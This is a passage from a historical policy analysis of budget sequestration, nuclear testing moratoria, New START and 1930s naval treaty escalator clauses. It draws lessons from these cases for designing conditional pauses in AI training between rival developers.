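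The National Security Archive finds it surprising that Yakovlev did not base his argument on Soviet security. Gorbachev had already accepted zero at Reykjavik, and the memorandum was about how to get the agreement signed, so Yakovlev's silence on the Pershing II does not prove that the missile was unimportant. His silence does suggest that the deadline the Soviets had in mind in 1987 was the end of Reagan's presidency, which nobody had designed as a bargaining device.

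The deployment probably made the treaty's terms possible by giving the West something to trade. There is much less reason to think that it brought the Soviets to agree by itself, since the negotiations made no progress until the Soviet leadership changed. Historians still lack access to the General Staff's archives, which might show how much the Pershing II influenced the officers who drafted the first Soviet version of the zero option.

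### The budget committee

The American law came out of a 2011 dispute over raising the legal limit on government borrowing. It capped the spending that Congress approves each year and set up a committee to find further savings. The Congressional Budget Office's *Estimated Impact of Automatic Budget Enforcement Procedures* estimated that the caps would save $0.9 trillion over a decade. Each party chose three senators and three members of the House of Representatives for the committee, and any seven of the twelve could approve a plan. Congress would have to vote on the plan quickly and without amendments, and a simple majority in each chamber could pass it.

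The U.S. *Budget Control Act of 2011* gave a joint congressional committee until 23 November 2011 to vote on a plan, with a goal of saving $1.5 trillion over ten years. Automatic spending cuts, known as the sequester, would begin on 2 January 2013 unless Congress enacted a committee bill by 15 January 2012 that saved at least $1.2 trillion.

The law specified how to calculate the cuts. Officials were to start with $1.2 trillion, subtract 18% for the interest the government would save by borrowing less, and spread the remaining $984 billion equally over nine years, which came to about $109 billion a year. Half would come from defence, which Republicans were keen to protect, and half from other programmes, which mattered more to Democrats. Officials needed no judgement to decide whether the trigger had occurred, and the president had to order the cuts even if he opposed them.

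Congress meant the cuts to be a threat. Phil Gramm, a former senator who had helped write the first sequester law in 1985, testified in May 2011 that the aim of that law had been to "force compromise and action", never to set off the cuts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Control Act* (2019).

The committee gave up on 21 November, two days before its deadline. It could not vote on a plan until its members had held an official cost estimate for 48 hours, so it had run out of time. In *Statement from Co-Chairs of the Joint Select Committee on Deficit Reduction*, Hensarling and Murray said they had been unable to bridge the members' "significant differences".

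### Why both parties preferred the cuts

The parties disagreed about taxes and benefits. Democrats proposed saving between $2 trillion and $3 trillion through spending cuts and higher taxes. Republicans wanted to save over $2 trillion, mostly by cutting spending. Each side made an offer that angered its own supporters. Republicans offered $300 billion in new tax revenue, although many of their colleagues had pledged never to raise taxes, and Democrats offered to cut hundreds of billions from health programmes. Neither offer was large enough for the other side.

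Compared with these concessions, the automatic cuts were less painful than they looked. Congress had divided the pain equally between the parties but left out what each cared about most. The cuts came with no tax increases, which Republicans most wanted to avoid. They also spared Social Security pensions, Medicaid (health care for people on low incomes) and food stamps, and could take no more than 2% from Medicare, the health programme for older people, so Democrats kept most of what they would have had to give up in a deal.

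The committee's November 2011 deadline was also weaker than it seemed, because the cuts would not start until January 2013, after a presidential election that each side hoped to win. Roll Call's *Super Committee Throws In the Towel* (2011) reported that the White House itself pointed out that Congress still had 13 months to replace the cuts. Los Angeles Times' *Super committee fails to agree on deficit-reduction plan* (2011) concluded that party leaders apparently thought failure would hurt them less than a painful compromise before the election.

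The political scientist James Thurber goes further in *Agony, Angst, and the Failure of the Supercommittee* (2012). He argues that the committee was bound to fail, and that Congress would not have delayed the cuts for more than a year if it had wanted to force a decision. He also reports that within a month of starting, members were discussing how to undo the cuts, especially those to defence, which is good evidence that they did not fully believe the threat. But "bound to fail" is too strong, because a deal required only one member to cross party lines, and both parties did move from their opening positions.

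Voters did not blame either party clearly enough to change its mind, and a party that expects its opponent to share the blame has little reason to make the first large concession. In a Gallup poll on the day the committee gave up, 55% blamed both parties equally, 24% mainly blamed the Republicans and 15% mainly blamed the Democrats.

### How Congress softened the cuts

President Obama said he would veto any attempt simply to cancel the cuts. Congress would then have needed a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override him, so the veto threat made the cuts harder to escape than the law alone did. But the two parties could still agree to change the cuts. Just before the cuts were due to begin, Congress and the president postponed them from January to March 2013 and reduced them by $24 billion, which left about $85 billion for that year. The parties had still not agreed on a replacement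 by March, so the cuts took effect.

Four later acts raised the spending limits that the automatic process had lowered. *Expiration of the Discretionary Spending Limits* (Lynch and Driessen, 2022) lists the amounts.

| Budget year | Act | Added to defence limit | Added to other programmes' limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 2013 | $22 billion | $22 billion |
| 2015 | 2013 | $9 billion | $9 billion |
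| 2016 | 2015 | $25 billion | $25 billion |
| 2017 | 2015 | $15 billion | $15 billion |
| 2018 | 2018 | $80 billion | $63 billion |
| 2019 | 2018 | $85 billion | $68 billion |
| 2020 | 2019 | $90 billion | $78 billion |
| 2021 | 2019 | $81 billion | $72 billion |

The original plan was to cut about $55 billion a year from each half of the budget. Until 2017, Congress restored less than half of that. From 2018, it restored more than the full amount. The defence limit for 2018 was $629 billion, above the $603 billion that the 2011 law had set before the automatic reduction. The limits expired after 2021. But Congress extended the cuts to benefits and other spending that continues without an annual vote. Those cuts were due to end in 2021, and by 2019 Congress had moved the end date to 2029.

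The threat of the sequester failed to produce a deal, but the sequester itself restrained spending for a while, which was part of the deal's purpose. Federal spending fell from an average of 23.7% of national income in 2009–2011 to 20.7% in 2012–2019. Lynch and Driessen attribute much of the fall to the 2011 law, although the end of emergency spending after the financial crisis also contributed.

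### The two cases compared

| | NATO's missiles | The budget cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Who bore the cost of failure? | Mainly the Soviet Union, though Western governments faced protests | Both parties, and people who relied on the programmes |
| Was the consequence reversible? | Yes, by removing the missiles | For future years, but not for money already withheld |
| Who could cancel it? | The United States and its allies | Congress and the president, by passing a law |
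| Could talks resume? | Yes, after more than a year | Yes, but without the committee's special voting rules |

The most important difference is who could cancel the consequence. The Soviets could get rid of the Pershing II only by giving NATO something in return. In Washington, the parties that had failed to agree could also soften the penalty, and they found it easier to agree on that than on taxes and benefits. Schelling's theory predicts this weakness when a consequence hurts everyone who controls it.

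NATO's threat was also easier to carry out than Congress's, because some NATO members wanted the missiles anyway, while hardly anyone in Congress wanted the cuts for their own sake. Oliver Barton writes in Gassert and colleagues' volume that for Britain "arms control was the price, not the prize". But a government with this view had little reason to make concessions before 1983.

Being able to reverse the deployment helped NATO more than the deadline did. Once the missiles were in place, NATO could offer to remove them in exchange for Soviet concessions for as long as they stayed. The budget cuts could have worked the same way after March 2013, but Congress could negotiate relief for a year or two at a time, so the parties never had to settle the larger dispute.

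### If the consequence were a pause

NATO threatened to escalate by deploying Pershing II missiles, which it could do without Soviet help. A threat to pause AI development unilaterally lacks that leverage because the rival would gain from the pause. To exert similar pressure, a pause would have to stop the party that refused to agree.

Both sides could arrange this by accepting in advance that large training runs will stop if they have not signed an agreement by a deadline. If neither could resume alone, each would have reason to make concessions for the right to train again, just as the removal of the missiles was worth concessions. But they would first have to agree to the automatic stop. A country that controlled its rival's chip supply could instead impose a stop by cutting off exports, although this would work slowly if the rival already had enough chips for its next run.

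As with the sequester, the two sides could agree to postpone a shared pause just before it started. The pause would also have to cover whatever each side most wanted to protect. If it exempted military models, for instance, both governments might avoid the loss that would have made them negotiate.

Even so, a default pause has an advantage over NATO's threat to deploy more missiles if talks failed. If AI talks fail and the pause holds, training still stops for a time, just as the sequester cut spending without a budget deal.

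The closest AI equivalent of NATO's decision would be a threat to start a larger training run unless a rival agreed to limits by a certain date. The threat would be credible from a company that wanted to train the model anyway. However, the training run would be much harder to reverse than a missile deployment. Inspectors could watch the two sides destroy their missiles, but a developer that deleted a model would keep what its researchers had learned and might keep a hidden copy.

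It would also take time that AI developers may not have. Eight years passed between NATO's decision and the treaty, and the missiles were in place for half of that time. Amodei's September warning about swarms of AI agents concerned only the next six to twelve months. Negotiators working to that timetable would not have time to break off talks for a year when the consequence took effect, so they would need to agree beforehand to keep meeting after the deadline.

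## What became of nuclear moratoria that depended on the other side's restraint?

Four times between 1958 and 1996, nuclear powers stopped testing weapons on condition that their rivals did the same. They began these pauses without a treaty, and each government judged for itself whether the others were complying. The pauses are therefore a close precedent for an AI developer's promise to hold back for as long as its rivals do. In 2025 Russia made a similar offer to limit the number of weapons it would deploy.

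### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing, but might resume if the United States went ahead with its planned test series. President Eisenhower complained in his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev* (1958) that the Soviets had "just concluded a series of tests of unprecedented intensity". Their offer came when a halt would disrupt Soviet testing least and American testing most. The United States carried out its series.

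That summer, experts from both sides met in Geneva and agreed that policing a test ban was technically possible. On 22 August, Eisenhower (1958) welcomed their conclusion in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* and proposed negotiations. He offered to suspend American tests for one year from the start of the talks, "unless testing is resumed by the Soviet Union". Britain made a similar offer. The United States would then renew its suspension year by year if an agreed inspection system was working.

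The talks opened on 31 October, and the Soviet Union tested twice in the first days of November. On 7 November, Eisenhower said that the continued Soviet testing released the United States from its offer to suspend tests, but that it would hold off for the time being (*Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, 1958). The Soviets then stopped, and the moratorium lasted almost three years. If Eisenhower's offer had obliged him to resume as soon as the Soviets tested, the moratorium would have ended in its first week.

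The promises became looser as the talks continued. Eisenhower let the American commitment expire at the end of 1959 and said only that the United States would give notice before testing again. The Soviet Union said it would not resume testing unless the Western powers did. France, which had promised nothing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960 and three more by April 1961.

On 30 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet government announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and cited the French tests among its reasons. Starting two days later, it set off more than 50 explosions in about two months, including the largest in history. Khrushchev had told his weapons scientists in July that testing would resume, while diplomats were still negotiating a ban in Geneva. The United States conducted an underground test within about two weeks of the first Soviet explosion but did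 not begin a new atmospheric series until April 1962.

Neither the United States nor Britain had tested during the moratorium, so the Soviets could claim to have kept their word only by counting France as part of the other side. A condition that refers to "the Western powers" leaves room for this kind of argument. The Americans mostly drew a different lesson, about being caught unprepared. In January 1963, Kennedy put off some underground tests to help new talks. In *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada* (Kennedy, 1963), he ruled out another "indefinite moratorium" and said the country was ready to resume testing at any time, which it did in February.

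### Osgood's small steps and Kennedy's pledge

In his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for hostile governments to begin cooperating before they trusted each other. He called it graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT. One side announces a concession in advance, explains that it is meant to reduce tension, and invites the other side to match it. It then carries out the concession on schedule, whether or not the other side has promised anything. The concession has to be easy to check and small enough that the country can still defend itself.

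If the rival reciprocates, the next step can be larger. If the rival does nothing, the first side continues with small steps for a while. If the rival takes advantage, the first side responds just firmly enough to undo the gain. Osgood believed that hostile governments see each other's offers as tricks, and that a series of kept promises would be harder to dismiss than one grand proposal. His method lacks the protection of a reciprocal pledge and relies on small steps to limit the damage if the rival never reciprocates.

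Kennedy took a similar step on 10 June 1963. In a speech at American University in Washington, he said that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not, and added, "We will not be the first to resume." He also announced talks in Moscow on a test ban. On 2 July Khrushchev said he would accept a ban that left out underground tests, and on 25 July negotiators initialled the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. According to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*, Khrushchev told the American negotiator on 26 July that he thought highly of the speech.

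The sociologist Amitai Etzioni later treated these months as a real-world trial of Osgood's approach. Kennedy's pledge fits that approach well, since he announced it in advance, asked for no promise in return and chose a kind of test that is hard to hide. But the United States gave up very little, because both countries had finished their atmospheric series by the end of 1962 and the pledge did not cover underground tests. Both leaders also had other reasons to want a treaty. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened them, the public was worried about fallout, and Khrushchev's quarrel with China made an understanding with Washington more attractive. The governments had also agreed to hold the talks before Kennedy spoke. His pledge probably helped by ensuring that no American test would sour the talks, but there is less reason to think that it made Khrushchev want a treaty.

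Kennedy also continued to prepare for the pledge to fail. Eight days after the speech, officials met to discuss future tests, including atmospheric tests overseas, and improvements to the Johnston Island test site in the Pacific, according to a list of documents published by the U.S. State Department. When Kennedy recommended the treaty to the Senate, he argued that secret tests large enough to matter would run a substantial risk of detection, and he said the United States would stay ready to resume testing if others cheated.

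China exploded its first nuclear bomb, in the atmosphere, in October 1964. The June pledge depended on the restraint of all "other states", so under it the United States could have resumed atmospheric testing at once. But the United States stayed in the treaty, which allowed a member to leave only if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, and then only after three months' notice.

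### Gorbachev's 19 months

On 28 July 1985, less than five months after taking office, Mikhail Gorbachev wrote to Ronald Reagan that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear tests on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. He revised the moratorium's condition several times, as the extensions listed in The Christian Science Monitor's *Ins and outs of Gorbachev's nuclear test ban* and later Soviet announcements show.

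| Announced | How long the Soviet Union would refrain | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| July 1985 | Until the end of 1985, or longer if the US also stopped | The US continued testing |
| January 1986 | Until 31 March | The US tested on 22 March |
| March 1986 | After 31 March, until the next US test | The US tested on 10 April |
| May 1986, after the Chernobyl accident | Until 6 August | The US continued testing |
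| August 1986 | Until 1 January 1987 | The US continued testing |
| December 1986 | Until the first US test of 1987 | The US tested on 3 February and the Soviet Union on 26 February |

In April 1986 the Soviet condition for resuming nuclear tests was clearly met. The Soviet government said it "declares itself free" of its commitment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ends 8-Month Moratorium*. But it did not resume testing, and a month later Gorbachev extended the pause.

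In December 1986, the Soviet government said it could not show restraint "indefinitely", having counted 24 American tests since its moratorium began (Los Angeles Times, 1986). Ten days earlier, a group of senior Soviet officials had proposed internally that the country resume testing after the first American test of the new year (Zaykov, Sokolov and colleagues, 1986). Announcing this plan in advance made it look as if Washington had ended the pause.

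Reagan refused to join the Soviet moratorium for several reasons, which *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026) traces in the archives. The United States was modernising its nuclear forces, while the Soviet programme had slowed. American officials thought the Soviets had carried out unusually many tests just before stopping. Reagan told reporters that they had "finished their tests" and that a joint halt would prevent the United States from catching up. Some in his administration suspected that the moratorium was really aimed at his planned missile defence. Others remembered 1961 and had resolved, as Reagan's adviser Jack Matlock put it, "never to be taken in again".

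Most of these were objections to a mutual moratorium, and more trust in Gorbachev would not have removed them. Reagan concluded in December 1985 that the United States would have to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons.

Gorbachev did not help the offer's chances by announcing it publicly a day after sending the letter. Matlock regarded this as typical Soviet procedure when Moscow expected no agreement. Reagan, who had learned what was coming, hurried out an invitation for Soviet experts to measure a test in Nevada, which the Soviet news agency dismissed as a distraction. According to an American government analysis in FBIS Trends (1986), the August 1986 extension was aimed mainly at Reagan's critics in Western Europe and the United States.

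Gorbachev followed an important part of Osgood's method by continuing his moratorium when the United States did not reciprocate. But he began by halting all tests and asked the Americans to do the same, instead of starting with a small step they could match. The Americans preferred to work on verification, where the two countries eventually made progress. Their experts met six times between July 1986 and July 1987, and in 1988 each side measured a test on the other's territory. In 1990 the two countries ratified two older treaties limiting the size of underground explosions.

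Bidgood and Revill think the moratorium contributed to this by reviving the subject. They cite the political scientist Alan Collins, who argued that Soviet persistence began to reduce Western suspicion. The claim is plausible but hard to test, because Gorbachev was making other concessions at the same time. The moratorium did not stop American testing.

A later exchange went much faster. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw or destroy most of its shorter-range nuclear weapons whether or not Moscow did the same. Before the announcement, he sent someone to brief Gorbachev and then telephoned him. Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. By then relations were good, both militaries had largely finished modernising, and the Soviet Union badly needed to save money. Bidgood and Revill suggest that a rival is more likely to match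 restraint when both sides have reached a similar stage of weapons development. This is discouraging for AI, where the leading developers are still improving their models quickly and each has reason to think its next model will matter most.

### The American law of 1992

Gorbachev's reply to Bush also included a one-year halt to nuclear tests. Russia maintained it after the Soviet Union broke up, and France paused its own tests in April 1992. This time the US Congress responded. According to the League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Weapons Testing Moratorium*, the House of Representatives voted 237 to 167 in June for a one-year moratorium that would end if the president certified that a former Soviet republic had tested. The Senate passed a more elaborate plan in August, 68 to 26.

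The Senate plan became law in October with some changes. It stopped tests for nine months, then allowed up to 15 for safety and reliability, and banned them after 30 September 1996. Under the U.S. Code's *Testing of nuclear weapons*, the ban would be "lifted" if a foreign state tested after that date. The amendment in the Congressional Record made funds for a test available only if the law permitted that test, so the pause was automatic. A president who wanted to test during it would have needed a new law, and Britain, which used the Nevada site, had to stop too.

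The first nine months of the moratorium ended on 1 July 1993. Two days later President Bill Clinton announced that the United States would not carry out the tests that the law now allowed. He extended the moratorium until at least September 1994, as long as no other nation tested. If one did, he would tell the Energy Department to prepare for tests and ask Congress to approve them.

China tested a bomb underground on 5 October 1993. It had never joined the moratorium, and American officials who had seen the preparations had asked it not to test. The test met Clinton's condition. He ordered the Energy Department to prepare for possible tests in 1994 but did not commit to holding any. The White House said the decision would depend on what tests would contribute to the safety of American weapons, how other countries behaved, how talks on a comprehensive test ban were going, and whether testing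 would encourage the spread of nuclear weapons.

In March 1994 Clinton extended the moratorium again. China tested six more times by July 1996, and France broke its own moratorium with six tests in 1995 and early 1996. The United States did not resume testing. In September 1996 the United States, China and France signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force because some of the countries that must ratify it have not done so.

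Resuming tests would have gained the United States little. It had carried out more than 1,000 and China about 40, so one more Chinese test hardly changed the balance between them. Resuming would also have put the test ban treaty at risk. When the Senate debated allowing further American tests in 1996, the White House warned that the proposal could derail the negotiations, according to the Congressional Record. The energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, said the moratorium had contributed significantly to American efforts against the spread of nuclear weapons.

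### Permission to resume and a duty to resume

Clinton's condition allowed the United States to prepare for testing and seek approval to resume, but it did not require a test. If it had, a country outside the moratorium could have ended it for everyone, because Russia would probably have found it hard to hold back while the United States was testing. Eisenhower was also free to test but not obliged to in November 1958, when he treated the Soviet tests as releasing him from his commitment but still held off. Gorbachev did much the same in April 1986.

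A condition that permits a government to resume testing but doesn't require it to can be a weak deterrent. China could reasonably guess that the United States would not resume over a single test, so Clinton's warning gave it little reason to stop. A firm promise to test might have deterred some governments more, but it probably would not have changed China's plans, because China was improving its warheads before a permanent ban arrived. Requiring a response makes more sense when the likely violator fears that response and the violation is serious enough to justify ending the whole arrangement.

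For an AI pause, it matters whether the parties leave open the decision to pause or the decision to resume. A developer that says it may pause once its rivals do has promised nothing, because it could have paused anyway. If it promises to stay paused but may resume once a rival trains a larger model, the promise binds it until that happens. Because resuming is optional, the remaining developers can also stay paused if a minor competitor breaches the agreement. Clinton's version added a useful middle stage, in which the government prepared to resume while deciding whether to do so. A leading developer could similarly prepare a training run after a breach without starting it.

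A clause that releases a party from a pause should also say how the pause is restored. On the 1992 law's wording, the ban on American testing was lifted when India tested in May 1998, and nothing in the law restores it once other countries stop testing. The United States still did not resume testing after India and Pakistan tested that year, or after North Korea's six tests between 2006 and 2017. But the ban had been lifted for 27 years when President Trump said in October 2025 that he had ordered nuclear testing to begin immediately. His energy secretary said a few days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

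### Russia's offer on New START

New START, a 2010 treaty, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It was due to expire on 5 February 2026 and could not be extended again. On 22 September 2025, President Putin said that Russia would observe these limits for one more year. RFE/RL quoted him as saying that this would be viable only if the United States "acts in a similar manner" and takes no steps to upset the existing balance of deterrence.

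The numerical part of the condition is clear, but the part about deterrence could cover almost anything, including American missile defences. In August 2025 Russia had ended another conditional restraint, its 2019 promise not to deploy missiles banned by the INF Treaty in any region until American ones appeared there. In an annex to Bidgood and Revill's study, the analyst Dmitry Stefanovich says he thinks the promise slowed the arms race in Europe somewhat, but he acknowledges the objection that Russia may simply have been unable to build many such missiles.

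The two superpowers had observed arms limits without a treaty in force before. VCDNP's *End of New START* points out that from 1981 they informally kept to SALT II, a 1979 arms treaty that the US Senate had not ratified. That lasted until late 1986, when the United States deliberately exceeded one of the treaty's limits.

Trump called Putin's proposal a good idea but never formally answered it. Negotiators in Abu Dhabi reportedly discussed a six-month informal understanding, which Russia confirmed and American officials did not (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). New START then expired. Trump wanted a new treaty, and his officials wanted it to cover Russia's shorter-range weapons and China's growing arsenal. Thomas DiNanno, an under secretary of state, said an extension would not have been "beneficial for the United States" (Fox News, 2026, *No limits, no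 inspections*). China refused to take part because its arsenal was much smaller.

On the eve of the pact's expiry, the Russian foreign ministry said that neither side was bound any longer, as WSOC-TV's *The last US-Russia nuclear pact expires* reported. A week later the foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would keep to the limits, but "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. Putin had asked the United States for a similar commitment, but Lavrov dropped that requirement and tied Russian restraint to what the United States did, so the arrangement could continue without an American reply.

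Stefanovich wrote in March 2026 that both countries seemed to be observing the limits. In August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that the two countries were holding no talks on the subject. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association told the newspaper that he had no information that the United States had exceeded the limits, though it was preparing to expand its forces. In November, a Russian-led military alliance expressed regret that Putin's proposal had not been taken up, according to *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen later that month and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported no date for the dialogue and no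 plans for arms control talks.

It is too early to call this a success. Neither country could have added hundreds of warheads quickly, so the first months after expiry were a weak test of their restraint. The warhead limit is also difficult to monitor without inspections, which stopped in 2020, as CISAC's *Responding to Putin's Proposal to Extend New START* explains. In January 2025, the US government judged that Russia might have exceeded the limit in 2024.

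### Detection, waiting and preparation

A nuclear explosion is much easier to detect than an extra warhead on an existing missile. Tests in the atmosphere scatter radioactive debris, and underground tests shake the ground. Four of the 24 American tests that the Soviets counted during their moratorium had never been announced, which suggests that they could detect tests in Nevada without American help. In 1986 American scientists set up their own instruments near the main Soviet test site. Governments could therefore base their restraint on what they observed instead of what the other side told them. An AI training run happens inside a building and leaves no debris, so detecting a violation of a training moratorium would be closer to detecting an extra warhead.

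Even a pause that everyone can observe may burden one side much more than the other. The Soviet Union had just finished testing when it offered to stop in 1958 and 1985, and both times the United States pointed this out and discounted the offer. A developer that calls for a pause soon after completing its largest training run should expect the same response. It could propose a start date that falls at a similar point in each developer's schedule, or give up something that others can see it still wants. A pause also becomes harder to sustain over time. Gorbachev was able to maintain his moratorium for 19 months partly because his weapons programme had slowed, but his own officials were pressing him to resume testing before it ended.

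Governments also used the pauses to prepare for their next tests. Soviet preparations in 1961 gave Moscow a head start of several months in atmospheric testing. Kennedy and Clinton also prepared, but as insurance, and the United States maintained its restraint in both cases. Outsiders can have trouble telling insurance from a planned breakout until the first explosion. A paused AI developer would face similar suspicion if it kept buying chips and designing its next model, so an agreement would need to specify how much of this work is allowed and who may see it.

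## What happened when automatic treaty clauses were set off?

The governments that stopped testing nuclear weapons mostly chose their response after a rival had broken the condition, but other agreements have fixed the response in advance. Naval treaties of the 1930s let members build more if a country outside the limits did, and these clauses took effect in 1936, 1937 and 1938. A 2015 UN resolution on Iran provided for old sanctions to return 30 days after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Three European governments triggered that provision in 2025.

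### The escalator clause of 1930

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of Britain, the United States and Japan. France and Italy could not agree on their own numbers and stayed outside these limits. Britain feared that their rivalry in the Mediterranean would threaten its security there, so the three countries added a safeguard as an afterthought, according to the New Zealand Herald's *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936). It became known as the escalator clause.

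Article 21 of the treaty, reproduced by Papers Past, let a member exceed its tonnage limits if it judged that new naval construction by a country outside the treaty materially affected its national security. The member had to tell the other two members how much extra tonnage it needed, in which types of ship, and why. It could then build without their consent, and they could increase their own tonnage proportionately.

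Britain first used the clause as a bargaining tool. *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936* (Hall, 1982) describes a provisional deal that British ministers brokered between France and Italy early in 1931. France reduced its claims by 78,000 tons but kept about 82,000 tons of submarines, far more than the 52,900 tons Britain had accepted for itself. Britain promised not to invoke the clause over this unless a coming disarmament conference failed to produce a better balance. The deal collapsed by May because the parties disagreed about when France could replace its old ships.

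Britain finally invoked Article 21 in July 1936, less than six months before the treaty expired. Other European countries had begun or planned more than 70 submarines, and Britain wanted to keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers that it was due to scrap. The United States said it would "very reluctantly" do the same. Japan announced it would keep extra submarines as well as destroyers, although Britain's increase was only in destroyers.

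In December Britain decided to keep five old cruisers too. Article 21 could be invoked only in response to new construction by an outsider, but the navy minister, Sir Samuel Hoare, cited the "deterioration of the general international situation" when he explained the decision to Parliament (Hansard (1936)). The United States had already told him that it would not object. Eleven days later Japan formally invoked the clause to keep 15,598 excess tons of submarines, as the Evening Post's *Escalator Clause* (1936) reported.

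The practical damage was small because the ships were old and the limits were about to end anyway. But the right to match an increase meant that one member's problem affected all three. Britain had acted because of navies in Europe, and its two treaty partners, which mainly worried about each other, both ended up with larger fleets in the Pacific.

### A gun limit that changed on a fixed date

Japan wanted a navy as large as the American one. When the other powers refused, it walked out of the next naval conference in January 1936. Britain, the United States and France signed a new treaty without Japan in March. The treaty limited the size of each ship and its guns but no longer limited the number of ships.

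The *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, reproduced by NavWeaps, limited battleship guns to a calibre of 14 inches, down from 16 under the Washington treaty of 1922. But if any of the five countries in the Washington treaty failed to accept 14 inches by 1 April 1937, the limit would return to 16 inches without anyone having to lodge a complaint or judge what a rival was doing.

In January 1937 Britain prepared to tell Japan that every other major naval power had accepted the 14-inch limit. It also planned to warn Japan against building anything that would make others invoke the new treaty's escalator clause and bring down the whole system, according to US Secretary of State Cordell Hull in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)*. Japan replied that it opposed limiting the type of ship without limiting the number, as Hull reported in *The Secretary of State to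 the Minister in Switzerland (Wilson)* (Hull, 1937). It formally declined on 27 March (Hansard, 1937), and five days later the limit rose to 16 inches. The treaty did not enter into force until July, so the 14-inch limit never applied to anyone.

The threat of larger guns gave Japan little reason to accept. Its rivals would only regain a right they had held since 1922, and Japan was secretly planning ships with 18-inch guns.

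The change mattered more to the members. In June the United States asked the other Washington powers to keep to 14-inch guns anyway, because it had to choose guns for two battleships already under construction, as the US State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham)* explains. Japan refused again, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Gun Calibres* (1937), and the Americans fitted 16-inch guns. Britain kept 14-inch guns in the battleships it had begun, which the Wanganui Chronicle's *Naval Gun Limitation* (1937) attributed to confidence in a new design. Changing guns would also have delayed the ships, which illustrates how a right to match a rival is worth less when the work takes years and has already started.

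### Raising the battleship limit in 1938

The treaty also limited battleships to 35,000 tons. Navy General Board points out that this limit had no automatic alternative, so the members had to negotiate any increase. Under Article 25, a member could exceed the limits if an outsider authorised, built or acquired a ship that broke them. The member first had to tell the others how far it meant to exceed them. The members would then try for three months to keep the departure as small as possible, after which each was free to act.

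In February 1938 Japan refused to reveal its shipbuilding plans, complaining that other countries had rejected its reasonable wishes on disarmament (ibiblio's *Events Leading Up to World War II*). The Americans suspected that it was building oversized battleships. According to the US State Department, foreign naval attachés in Tokyo had thought since late 1936 that ships of 50,000 tons were possible. But Article 25 applied only if there was an actual ship, and Hull (1938), in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, conceded that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of one.

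Hull preferred Article 26, which covered other changes of circumstances and required no proof about a particular ship, but its terms freed a member only from its building programme for the year. He agreed to use Article 25, and in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)* he proposed justifying this on the grounds that Japan's silence left the members no alternative but to accept the reports they had received.

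The suspicion was correct. Japan had started building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons, in November 1937. The condition in Article 25 had been met for months, but the members could not prove it.

The United States formally invoked the clause around the end of March. France said it would not do so unless another European power exceeded 35,000 tons, according to Papers Past's *Naval Force*. Hull wanted no new limit. At a meeting in April, the French feared that having no limit would encourage other European navies to build, and the British argued that any reasonable ceiling, "even a high one", was better than none (Joseph Kennedy, in *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy) to the Secretary of State*).

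The three governments signed a new limit of 45,000 tons on 30 June, as the three months were running out. Duff Cooper, then the British navy minister, called it the lowest figure on which they could agree and said Britain would stay at 40,000 for the time being (Hansard, 1938). Germany signed a similar protocol the same day. The Soviet Union followed in July (Timaru Herald, *Naval Policy*, 1938) and Italy in December (UK Parliament, *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936*, 1938).

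### Did the clauses keep the naval limits alive?

Escape clauses probably made the 1936 treaty possible. President Roosevelt would accept limits on the size of ships without limits on their number only if the treaty had an escape clause in case an outsider exceeded the size limits. The 1938 consultation also produced a ceiling that six naval powers accepted, although the United States had gone in wanting complete freedom.

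Hall writes that the treaty's loopholes seemed "big enough to steam a battleship through", and concludes that the naval agreements of the mid- to late 1930s had no effect on what their signatories did. The treaty's limit constrained little because it could be raised whenever someone wanted a larger ship, and the members raised it within a year of the treaty's entry into force. The new limit still reassured France that its neighbours would not build anything bigger, but only for as long as they kept their word.

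There is less reason to blame the clauses for the collapse. Japan had already left when the members wrote the 1936 versions, and a rigid treaty would have forced the United States to choose between leaving it and falling behind. Andrade found in *United States Naval Policy in the Disarmament Era, 1921-1937* that disarmament conferences were less likely to succeed when the antagonisms between countries were more fundamental. By 1938 Japan was fighting a war in China, which limits on gun calibres could not have settled. War in Europe made the limits irrelevant in 1939.

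### How snapback reverses the veto

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Security Council Resolution 2231 endorsed this agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), and provided for ending the Council's earlier sanctions.

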